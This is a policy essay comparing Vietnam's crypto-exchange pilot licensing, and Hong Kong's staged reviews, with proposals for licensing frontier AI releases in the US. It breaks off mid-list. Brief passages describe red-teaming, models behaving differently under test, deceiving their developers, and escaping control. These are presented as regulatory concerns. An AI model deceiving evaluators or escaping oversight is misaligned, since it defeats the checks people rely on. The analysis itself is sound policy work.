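# Lessons from pilot licensing of new financial markets for licensing frontier AI

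## How a pilot licence works, with Vietnam's crypto exchanges as the example

Pilot licensing is a way to open a new market under temporary rules. A government admits a small number of firms, watches how they and their customers behave, and then writes permanent law. The method is most familiar from finance. In recent years several governments have applied it, or something close to it, to crypto exchanges, which are online marketplaces where people buy and sell digital tokens such as Bitcoin and often leave them for safekeeping.

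Governments face a similar problem with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of the day. To license the release of such models, an authority would have to decide what evidence developers must submit and in what order, which agencies should examine it, and how to limit the damage from a wrong decision. It would have only a short record of what goes wrong in practice to guide it. Financial regulators have faced the same choices over crypto. Vietnam's scheme shows the parts of a pilot unusually clearly because nearly the whole design is in one legal text of nineteen articles.

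### Licences, registrations, sandboxes and pilots

A licence is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. An authority grants it once the applicant has shown that it meets conditions fixed in advance, and can withdraw it later. Registration involves less scrutiny before a firm may start. The firm gives the authority its name, its owners and a description of its business, and the authority adds it to a list. The authority usually checks that the form is complete, but rarely judges whether the firm is fit to do the work. Registration can still be as binding as a licence, because operating without either may be an offence.

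A state issues a pilot licence under temporary rules, usually with limits on scope, so that it can learn before it writes permanent law. A full licence comes under permanent rules, and normally any firm that meets them can get one at any time.

People often confuse pilots with regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which an authority lets selected firms test a product under relaxed or adapted rules, typically for some months, and it need not lead to a licence. The clearest difference is what happens to the firms left out. A firm outside a sandbox carries on under the ordinary law, whereas a firm without a pilot licence has to stay out of the market or leave it by a set date. Governments use the labels loosely, so a scheme's name is weak evidence of which it is.

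A dossier is the set of documents and proofs that an applicant must submit. Some authorities require it all at once, while others divide it into stages, and the applicant must pass each stage to reach the next. Staging makes weak applicants drop out early and gives serious ones feedback before they have paid for the whole application. Approval in principle is a provisional approval that lets the applicant prepare, for instance by hiring staff or raising money, but not yet operate, or operate only within limits. How much it is worth depends on what the authority examined before granting it, which is one of the issues in the Vietnamese case.

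### What Vietnam wanted from a pilot

Vietnamese customers trade large amounts of crypto although the country has no licensed exchange. The data firm Chainalysis put Vietnam's crypto activity at 122.2 billion dollars for the year to June 2026, second in South-East Asia to Singapore's 284.1 billion, according to *Công ty tài sản số liên quan con trai ông Nguyễn Đức* (2026) in the online newspaper VnExpress. The state had little oversight of this trading because it took place on platforms the state had not approved.

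Besides control, officials hope to make crypto assets a new source of capital for the economy, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam moves to launch digital asset market as new capital channel* (2026). They are trying to balance the two aims by keeping domestic access narrow at the start, which limits early risk, while still seeking foreign money (Viet Nam News, *Việt Nam restricts domestic access in pilot crypto market*, June 2026).

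The legal basis is the Government of Vietnam's *Resolution 05/2025/NQ-CP on piloting the crypto asset market in Vietnam* (2025), in force since 9 September 2025. One licence covers four businesses: running a trading market, trading crypto on the firm's own account, holding customers' tokens, and running a platform where other companies issue new tokens. Trading, issuing and payment must all be in Vietnamese dong. Newly issued tokens must be backed by real assets, and only foreigners may buy them.

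Article 7 allows only foreign investors and Vietnamese investors who already hold crypto to open accounts. The Resolution does not cap the number of customers or turnover, so the government is restricting exposure by type of investor. That does little to limit losses if the people already in the market are numerous and trade heavily, as the Chainalysis figure suggests.

### The entry conditions

Article 8 sets the conditions. The applicant must be a Vietnamese company with paid-in charter capital (the money its owners have put in) of at least 10 trillion dong, about 380 million dollars. VnExpress' *Công ty tài sản số liên quan Techcombank tăng vốn* (2026) reports an explanation from an official of the State Securities Commission, which receives the applications. The official said the minimum was set at this level because these firms will trade, settle payments and hold assets all at once,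 and because they need enough money to compensate investors when something goes wrong.

The ownership rules are more intricate:

- Institutions must contribute at least 65% of the capital.
- More than 35% of the capital must come from at least two organisations that are commercial banks, securities firms, fund managers, insurers or technology companies.
- Every institutional owner must have made a profit in each of the two years before the application, with clean audits for both.
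- No person or organisation may put money into more than one licensed exchange.
- Foreigners may hold at most 49%.

An exchange's general director needs two years' experience in the operations of a financial firm, and its chief technology officer needs five years in information technology at a financial or technology company. The exchange must also employ at least ten people with cybersecurity qualifications and ten more with securities licences.

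It must have ten written procedures as well. They deal with:

1. risk management and information security
2. the platform for issuing tokens
3. custody of client assets
4. trading and payment
5. the firm's own dealing
6. money laundering and terrorist financing
7. disclosure of information
8. internal control
9. monitoring of transactions
10. conflicts of interest, complaints and compensation

Finally, the firm's information system must meet Level 4 of the five security levels in Vietnam's 2015 law on information security before it goes into operation.

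Most of this concerns the company and its paperwork. An examiner can learn from the dossier who owns the exchange, how much capital it has and what it has promised to do. Little in Article 8 relates to how the trading system performs, apart from the security grade and a general requirement for suitable premises and technology. The Resolution does not provide for a trial run before the licence is granted.

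### A dossier in two parts

Article 9 lists eight items for the dossier, and Article 10 splits them into two filings.

| | Part one | Part two |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant files | Application form and company charter; registration certificate; staff list with contracts; the ten procedures | List of shareholders with their accounts and commitments; papers on the premises; the police ministry's appraisal of the Level 4 security file; proof of capital |
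| Who examines it | Finance ministry | Finance ministry, with the police ministry and the central bank |
| Time allowed | Ministry answers within 20 days | Applicant files within 12 months; the three agencies then have 30 days |
| Result | A document that lets the applicant go on to part two | Licence, or a written refusal with reasons |

The order makes commercial sense because staff lists and procedures cost little to produce, and few investors would commit 380 million dollars of capital before the ministry had reviewed anything. Several other countries review financial firms in similar stages.

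The document the finance ministry issues at the end of part one is the closest the scheme comes to approval in principle. At that point the ministry has found only that four kinds of paperwork are complete and valid, and the applicant may not open for business even on a small scale. The applicant proves that it meets the capital and ownership rules only in part two.

The police ministry (formally the Ministry of Public Security) reviews each application twice. It first appraises the applicant's security file by itself, because that appraisal is one of the papers in part two, and then it takes part in the 30-day joint review. The file it appraises is a proposal for Level 4 security. The working system must also reach Level 4 by the start of operations, but Article 10 does not provide for a separate inspection between the licence and the opening day.

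The longest lawful route for an applicant whose papers are in order takes 415 days, or a little over thirteen and a half months. The authorities have the first 20 days and the last 30, and the applicant has the 12 months in between. If a firm applied when applications opened on 20 January 2026 and every period ran its full length, it would have its answer around 11 March 2027.

In practice the route can be longer. The 20 days begin when the ministry has a complete and valid filing, and the Resolution does not limit how often an applicant may try again after a rejection. If the ministry misses its deadline, the applicant does not automatically get a licence. Only the applicant faces a hard deadline. The ministry stops processing the application if the papers for part two are missing or incomplete after 12 months.

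### Duties after the licence, and how a firm loses it

A new licensee has seven working days to announce its opening date and must begin operating within 30 days, or the finance ministry starts proceedings to revoke the licence. A firm therefore cannot hold one of the scarce licences without using it. The exchange must keep clients' money and tokens separate from its own, store transaction records for at least ten years on servers in Vietnam, and compensate customers as the law prescribes when they lose assets through a security breach, cyberattack or fraud.

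It must also report on the market by the tenth of each month to the finance ministry, the police ministry and the central bank. The finance ministry has since issued Circular 165/2026, which takes effect on 18 December 2026 and will require exchanges to report daily and notify the authorities of technical incidents within 24 hours, according to Viet Nam News' *Ministry issues new rules for crypto-asset market* (2026). The ministry issued these rules before any exchange had opened, so it does not yet know whether it can use the information it will receive.

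The finance ministry may suspend or end one or more of a licensee's activities. The firm then has 60 days to remedy the cause, and if it fails, the ministry revokes the licence. The ministry also revokes the licence after bankruptcy or merger, and it must respond within five working days if the firm or another competent authority requests revocation. A firm that loses its licence must stop its activities at once and, within 45 days, move all client assets to another licensed exchange chosen by the client or, failing that, by the ministry. If the first licensee fails while it is still the only one, the Resolution provides no other destination for the assets.

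Licensing has little effect if customers can keep trading elsewhere, so the Government of Vietnam set a delayed penalty. Six months after the first exchange gets its licence, any Vietnamese investor who trades outside the licensed exchanges becomes liable to administrative fines or prosecution, even if the other four places have not been filled by then.

Decree 284/2026 of July 2026 set the fines. An investor who uses an unlicensed platform can be fined up to 50 million dong, about 1,900 dollars (Viet Nam News, *Việt Nam fines crypto traders up to $1,900 for using unlicensed platforms*, 2026). A business that provides crypto services without a licence can be fined up to 200 million dong, according to *Cung cấp dịch vụ liên quan đến tài sản mã hóa* (2026) on the government's news site, Báo Chính phủ. That is one fifty-thousandth of the capital a lawful exchange must raise, so the fine alone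 is a weak deterrent for a large foreign platform. Much therefore depends on the threat of criminal charges and on pressure on customers. Customers are under no such pressure for now, since *Nhà đầu tư chưa bị xử phạt khi chưa có sàn* (Mai, 2026) reported in August that investors would face no fines from 1 September as long as Vietnam had no official exchange.

### The state's own terms

The finance ministry, working with the police ministry and the central bank, may select up to five exchanges for the pilot. The Resolution has no rule for choosing among applicants if more than five qualify. Since all qualified applicants meet the same minimum conditions, one that was not selected would have little basis to contest the decision.

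The finance ministry must report on the pilot to the prime minister every six months. After the pilot ends, the ministry must carry out a full review and propose permanent policy. If risks to financial stability, social order or the public interest appear sooner, it must bring the government a plan to suspend, change or end all or part of the pilot.

Article 17 also requires the state to protect the officials who develop and guide the scheme from "risks arising from the new nature of the crypto asset market", unless they break the law. This is presumably because officials who expect blame for every failed exchange will refuse or delay every application. The text does not specify which risks it covers, and it also seems to protect an official who approved a careless firm without breaking any law.

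The pilot lasts five years, from 9 September 2025 to September 2030. Under Article 18, the market then keeps operating under the Resolution until the state changes or replaces the rules, so the government can let the pilot continue by doing nothing.

### Seven applications

Applications opened on 20 January 2026, when the finance ministry issued Decision 96/QD-BTC. The decision introduced procedures for issuing, adjusting and revoking licences (Bạch, 2026, *New procedures for pilot cryptocurrency asset market introduced*). It took effect the same day and was the first working route to a crypto licence in Vietnam, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Begins Accepting License Applications for Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026). Adjustments cover changes to details such as a licensee's name, head office, capital or legal representative, and the finance ministry has seven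 working days to decide on them. A licensee that moves its head office must get a new security appraisal from the police ministry.

The head of Techcom Securities, a brokerage linked to the large bank Techcombank, said approval would take perhaps three months, according to The Investor's *Techcom Securities files application to trade digital assets*. Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng was aiming for an exchange in pilot operation from the second quarter of 2026, according to the news site Index.vn (2026).

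Seven firms applied, and in March the finance ministry found five of the filings valid and two incomplete (Dang and Minh, 2026, *Vietnam considers pilot licenses for 5 digital asset exchanges*). The five were VIXEX, LPEX, CAEX, TCEX and Vietnam Digital Assets. Most have a bank, a brokerage or a conglomerate behind them. CAEX's founders include the securities arm of the bank VPBank, TCEX is linked to Techcombank, and Vietnam Digital Assets is an affiliate of the property and tourism company Sun Group.

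Lao Dong's *5 businesses with valid dossiers are considered for licenses for cryptocurrency exchanges* listed the capital of four of the five at that stage, and all four were far below the 10 trillion dong minimum. VIXEX had 1 trillion, TCEX 101 billion, CAEX 25 billion and LPEX 6.8 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the minimum. Vimexchange, a subsidiary of the pharmaceutical company Vimedimex, had reached 10 trillion soon after its founding in June 2025, according to the state news agency's site VietnamPlus, but it was not among the five. So capital did not decide who got through part one, as the design of the dossier would lead one to expect.

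LPEX is an example of how much an applicant can change between the two filings. Three individuals founded it in September 2025 with stakes of 40%, 30% and 30%, which could not satisfy the rule that institutions contribute 65%. In late April 2026 it registered a new name, Sacom Crypto Asset Exchange (SCEX), which ties it to the bank Sacombank. Index.vn dates a first capital increase, from 6.8 to 360 billion dong, to February, before the ministry's result, so the figure in the March press was probably out of date. Even the higher sum was under 4% of what the firm needed. In early September, Dân trí's *Một sàn giao dịch tiền số liên quan ông Nguyễn Đức Thuỵ* (2026) reported a further fourteenfold increase. By 14 October SCEX had the required 10 trillion dong, all in cash, and a different legal representative.

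All this is lawful, and splitting the dossier into two parts more or less encourages it. But by the autumn, the firm whose papers the ministry had checked in the spring had different funding, a different name and at least partly different management. The Resolution regulates such changes for firms that already hold a licence, but it doesn't require an applicant midway through the process to file part one again. The safeguard is the joint review at the end, when the three agencies have the complete dossier, provided they recheck the staff lists and procedures that the finance ministry has already accepted.

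The press has also been unclear about what the March result was. TechNode Global named TCEX and SCEX as the first two to reach the preliminary round, while Lao Dong's *SCEX completes the first evaluation round of encrypted assets* treated the completion of that round as later than the March finding. The difference affects the deadline for part two, which is 12 months from the date of the ministry's formal document. If the ministry issued the documents in March 2026, the firms have until March 2027, and any firm that received its document later has 12 months from that later date.

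CAEX has made the most public progress. *Foreign investors hold over 10% stake in CAEX after capital hike* (Dang and Bach, 2026) reports that CAEX raised its capital from 25 billion to 10 trillion dong in April, with foreigners holding 10.6%, most of it held by OKG Ventures. *Khi nào Việt Nam có sàn giao dịch tài sản mã hóa* ("When will Vietnam have a crypto-asset exchange"; Khương, 2026) covers CAEX's announcement on 22 October that the police ministry's cybersecurity department had appraised its Level 4 file. The appraisal came six months after the capital increase, which suggests that the security work was slower, though that depends on when CAEX submitted the file, a date it did not give in its announcement.

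In the same article, Tô Trần Hòa, a senior official in the securities commission's unit for the crypto market, described Level 4 security, the ten procedures and the 10 trillion dong in capital as requirements that firms meet after they get the licence. The Resolution requires the procedures, the proof of capital and the security appraisal in the dossier, before the licence. The two accounts may be compatible on security, since the working system has until opening day to reach the standard. They conflict on the capital and the procedures, and there the legal text is the better guide. The official may have been using "licence" loosely for the ministry's document at the end of part one, which would make this the second case of people taking that document for more than it is.

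TCEX reached 10 trillion dong in November and announced on the 11th that its legal papers and its Level 4 file were ready. VnExpress described the firm as preparing to join the pilot and mentioned no licensed exchange. By then the government had missed its second-quarter target by more than four months, but it had not broken the timetable in its own Resolution, under which a firm that started in January could still be waiting the following March. The pilot's five-year term began in September 2025, so fourteen of its sixty months had passed without a licensed exchange to learn from.

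## Where government control over frontier AI releases stands

No country has a statute that licenses frontier AI the way Vietnam's Resolution licenses crypto exchanges. China comes closest, with rules for public chatbots. The United States has an arrangement that was put together hastily between April and August 2026, and people disagree about whether it amounts to a licence. The US arrangement matters most because the three developers with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) are American or belong to American companies.

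### Frontier models and the tests before release

"Frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models, so an unchanged model can drop off the frontier within months. Lawmakers need a more fixed measure, and most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the main bill in the US House uses 10²⁶. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) explains that compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows the figure before training starts and reaching the threshold requires expensive hardware. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and a little extra training after the main run can change what a model can do.

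Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release. Evaluators usually start from a harm they want to rule out, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They set the model tasks that someone causing that harm would have to complete, give it tools and many attempts, and compare the results with those of human experts or with a threshold chosen in advance. They then test the safeguards by trying to persuade or trick the model into bypassing them, known as red-teaming. Success on a task shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence because more skilful testers might have got a different result.

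### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that officials began to treat model releases as a security matter. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which instructed a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to write a framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the framework covers.

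Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. Export controls normally require a company to get a government licence before it supplies a listed technology to foreigners. An online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, which is presumably why the models went offline for everyone. De Mooy puts the shutdown at nineteen days, so it would have ended around 1 July. Universities, hospitals and banks that had built services on these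 models lost access without warning, and the government had published no criteria for restoring it.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, meaning organisations allowed to use a model before its general release. It had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand, and it shared the partners' names with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everybody that day. Twelve days later, on 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

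The executive order required a finished framework by early August. The administration reportedly completed it on time, called it voluntary and declined to publish it. Several senators have written to the administration asking what the framework contains. Days after the order, according to De Mooy, the administration also reportedly directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses.

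### Whether this is a licence

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates it. The government now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may have it. On this reading, the export controls were the decisive step because every later request came from an administration that had just taken a competitor's products off the market. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation, also calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

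The administration says that developers take part voluntarily and that the order itself rules out a mandatory licence. In September Trump said that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Rozen 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters). If the administration is right, the controls on Anthropic were an ordinary use of export law against a dangerous technology, and OpenAI simply agreed to a reasonable request. De Mooy accepts part of this legal argument, since an executive order cannot create a licensing regime unless Congress has already granted the power.

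That argument is right about the order, but it doesn't account for the export controls, which rest on separate powers and took two models offline. A developer planning a launch has to consider both the order and the controls. The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is harder to establish because it rests mostly on the timing, but Altman's complaint shows that the company would have preferred a full launch.

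"Licence" may still be too generous a word. An applicant that meets the conditions for a licence has a claim to a yes, whereas American developers face something closer to a veto, without the protections that normally come with a licence. De Mooy proposes five questions that any legitimate review should be able to answer, and Vietnam's published rules answer most of them better than what is publicly known of the American framework:

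| Question | US review of frontier models | Vietnam's exchange pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What falls under it? | Models the NSA's director selects on a classified benchmark | Any business running a crypto exchange |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on when the clock starts or what happens when it stops | 20 days for part one and 30 for part two, but no automatic licence if the state is late |
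| Who may use the product in the restricted phase? | About 100 organisations, on unpublished criteria | Foreign investors, and Vietnamese investors who already hold crypto |
| What can a refused firm do? | No published route of appeal | Read the written reasons and apply again |
| What does the public learn? | Whatever the government or the developer chooses to disclose | The rules themselves and each licensee's opening date |

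De Mooy thinks the government could do better without giving away its secrets. For decades the US has published the technical thresholds that trigger export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI, and also wants developers to be allowed to release a model once the 30 days run out, unless the government invokes a named legal power and states its grounds.

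The Center for American Progress concedes that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries about what an administration can do with unpublished criteria. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, partly over the department's attempt to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Center also gives a hypothetical example in which a president names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. Outsiders would have trouble finding out if this happened under a secret framework.

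### What Congress has before it

Two proposals would write federal control into law. The one with a public text is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, earlier in the summer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state law.

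The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

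The duties depend on the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It also faces outside assessment of whether its precautions are adequate.

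The bill would license the private verifiers who carry out those assessments. It relies on published frameworks, audits and incident reports to oversee the models themselves. A framework must explain how the developer checks each model against its own risk thresholds and then decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and would also receive registrations, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

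Under the bill, precautions are acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. No evaluator can yet calculate this with any confidence, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement. The section on updating the thresholds lets the Under Secretary raise them but does not provide for lowering them, although better training methods are likely to make dangerous models possible with less compute.

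The Senate proposal goes further towards a licence. Senators John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof from developers and send government auditors to test their products, according to Rozen. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. The senators had not published the text by mid-September.

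A licensing requirement would keep an unexamined model off the market, whereas under the power to block in the Senate draft, as reported, the model could go on sale unless officials noticed the danger and acted in time. The current arrangement most obviously lacks the draft's provision for a court challenge.

Support for the Senate bill rose and fell within a month. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources saw it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna wanted to go further than the bill. Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development, and Khanna called for a new federal agency to certify new models.

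By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce anything before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on advanced developers, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

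Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then hold both chambers, which improves the prospects for stricter rules (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But Trump can still veto them, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto to push Congress towards lighter regulation that deals with a few core concerns (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Roll Call reported in September that Trump's opposition to regulation was already making consensus difficult (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

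In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a White House task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US regulator of financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. The task force has four leaders and no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It is meant to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and Clayton may let the industry form a self-regulatory body (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

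The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It started with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). If the clock began with the charter, it runs out around mid-February 2027, a few weeks into the new Congress. Without statutory authority, the task force has to rely on the companies' cooperation or on other agencies' powers to get those reports.

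### What other governments require

The EU does not require approval before release. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and it can order a model off the market. Under China's interim rules of 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and be filed with the authorities before it opens to the public. Officials test these services and can hold them back, so the filing works much like a licence. Political content is one of the officials' main concerns, and the filing requirement doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. California's,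 for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In ARI's assessment, no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's precautions to be good enough for the risks.

### The case for licensing and the case against

Proposals to license frontier AI predate the events of 2026. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate after the fact: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open release. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators a view of the industry,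 and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option.

The main argument for checking a model before release is still that nobody can recall it once strangers have copied its weights (the numbers that make it work), whereas regulators can recall a faulty car. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best and has the strongest commercial reason to be optimistic about it. ARI finds that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own voluntary safety commitments. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked for binding government standards and independent testing before models are deployed, including inside the companies.

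Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) is the most careful examination of the opposite case. Daniel Carpenter is a historian of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. The paper finds that frontier AI is in several respects a poor fit for approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and makes its permission depend on the results. The regulated product is hard to define, since the same model appears in many versions and applications. Several actors build, adapt and deploy it. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the worst harms, which may spread well beyond the product's users.

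A drug regulator can define a patient group and a disease and then count outcomes. If an AI regulator has no equivalent experiment, it may end up approving every properly prepared application or refusing everything unfamiliar. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better testing and experience with lighter forms of regulation could remove some of the obstacles to approval, which is a reason to look at pilots.

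Another objection is that licensing can protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. They can pay for lawyers and evaluations far more easily than new companies can, and once they hold a licence, they have an interest in keeping the conditions demanding. Smaller developers complain that leading companies ask for regulation for this reason. Londono, who argues for light rules, adds that stricter ones would harm innovation. How serious these problems are depends on where the threshold is set. The very-large tier of the FRONTIER Act would apply to a handful of companies that could easily afford an evaluation, while a fixed threshold could cover many more as training became cheaper.

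A licence that covered only release would also miss what happens before it. The groups that signed the Senate letter complained that companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. To reach those cases, the licence would have to cover a company's own use of the model, as the framework requirement in the FRONTIER Act does.

Critics of the 2026 arrangement worry about abuse of discretion. That worry is a reason to distrust any official who can block a release, but it also favors a statute, because officials already have that power and are using it without published rules. The remaining dispute is mostly empirical. It concerns whether tests before release are good enough to support a decision, and whether a state can learn to make such decisions without doing great damage in the process.

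### Five differences between an exchange and a model

Financial pilots are useful evidence on the second issue only as far as financial markets resemble frontier AI. The two differ in five ways, any of which could make a design feature that works for exchanges fail for AI.

1. **Can the authority measure the risk beforehand?** Examiners can count an exchange's capital, check that it holds its customers' tokens and grade its security, and they know from experience how exchanges fail. An evaluator of a model can establish some dangerous abilities but cannot prove the absence of others. The model may also behave differently under test. The FRONTIER Act even lists a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially higher risk.

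2. **Does the harm grow with the number of users?** An exchange with a thousand customers can lose only what a thousand customers have deposited, so a cap on customers limits the damage. For a model this is true of everyday harms such as bad advice. It is not true of the worst ones, since a single user could be enough to build a weapon with its help. For those harms it matters more who the first users are than how many there are.

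3. **Can money repair it?** Vietnam set its capital minimum partly so that exchanges could compensate investors, and a customer who gets the money back is close to whole. Money cannot do that for 50 deaths. The victims of an AI catastrophe would probably also include many people who had never used the model and had no contract with its developer.

4. **Is the licensee within reach?** Foreign exchanges can serve customers online from anywhere, which is why Vietnam threatens its own investors with fines. The US government has the leading AI developers on its own territory and showed in June that it could take their models offline. It has much less hold over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and none over copies of a model whose weights are already public. Most other governments are in a weaker position still, since their main lever over a foreign developer is access to their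 market.

5. **Does the licensed thing stay the same?** Exchanges change too, as SCEX did when it acquired new funding and a new name between its two filings. But its business remained the one that the ministry had agreed to consider. A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or release its weights within weeks of a test. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with this by treating some changes as substantial modifications that need a new risk assessment. De Mooy points to a harder version of the problem, in which the danger comes from many models working together, each of which may have passed its own review.

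## Dossiers examined in stages

A staged dossier, such as Vietnam's two-part one, works only if what the authority accepted in the first part is still true when it decides on the last. This condition usually holds, at least approximately, for a crypto exchange, but it may not hold for an AI model.

A staged dossier gives the applicant an interim decision to show investors, but keeps the business closed until the last part is approved. Two other arrangements look much the same from outside. A conditional licence lets the firm open straight away, provided that it meets certain requirements later or stays within limits until it does, so customers are exposed while the checking continues. In a single long review, the applicant files everything at once and waits for one answer. Officials may ask questions along the way, but they make no interim decision. Real schemes mix these forms, as Hong Kong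 and Dubai have both done.

Staging spares applicants early expense and lets an authority check a design on paper before checking whether it works. For example, an exchange's written procedures might require two employees to approve every large withdrawal of customers' tokens. An examiner can judge from the document whether two approvals are enough, but someone has to test the finished system to find out whether the software blocks a withdrawal with only one approval.

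A scheme can save applicants money without separating those two checks. Vietnam's mostly works this way, because the security file in part two is still a proposal.

### Hong Kong's two reports

Since June 2023, anyone who runs a crypto trading platform in Hong Kong, or actively markets one to investors there, has needed a licence from the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's markets regulator. This is a full licence under permanent rules, not a pilot, but the SFC originally separated design from operation much more clearly than Vietnam does.

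The SFC required each applicant to hire an outside assessor, who wrote two reports. According to its *External assessment reports for licence applications*, platforms' applications had been taking longer than others, partly because the businesses were complex and partly because some applicants did not understand what the regulator expected.

The firm submitted a Phase 1 report with its application, in which the assessor judged whether the platform's planned procedures were clearly written and met the rules on matters such as custody, customer checks, market surveillance and cybersecurity. If the SFC was satisfied, it gave approval in principle. The firm then carried out its plans, and the assessor wrote the Phase 2 report on whether the systems worked as intended. Final approval depended on that report. An assessor could not examine a system it had supplied, but the applicant still chose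 the assessor.

The SFC soon changed the order. Hong Kong's law let 11 platforms keep operating while they awaited a decision, and from June 2024 the SFC inspected all of them, according to the Legislative Council's *Regulation of Virtual Asset Trading Platforms* (2025). In December it gave four of them conditional licences before they had completed the second assessment. Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Licenses Virtual Asset Trading Platforms* (2024) reported that they could do only a restricted range of business, and only after correcting the faults inspectors had found. They also had to pass an independent penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into the system. The SFC would lift the restriction once it was satisfied with the second assessment.

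For new applicants, the SFC dropped the first report altogether on 16 January 2025. The law firm Charltons' *Hong Kong SFC Streamlines Licensing Process for Virtual Asset Trading Platforms* (2025) sets out the new order:

1. The applicant files its written policies and proposes an assessor.
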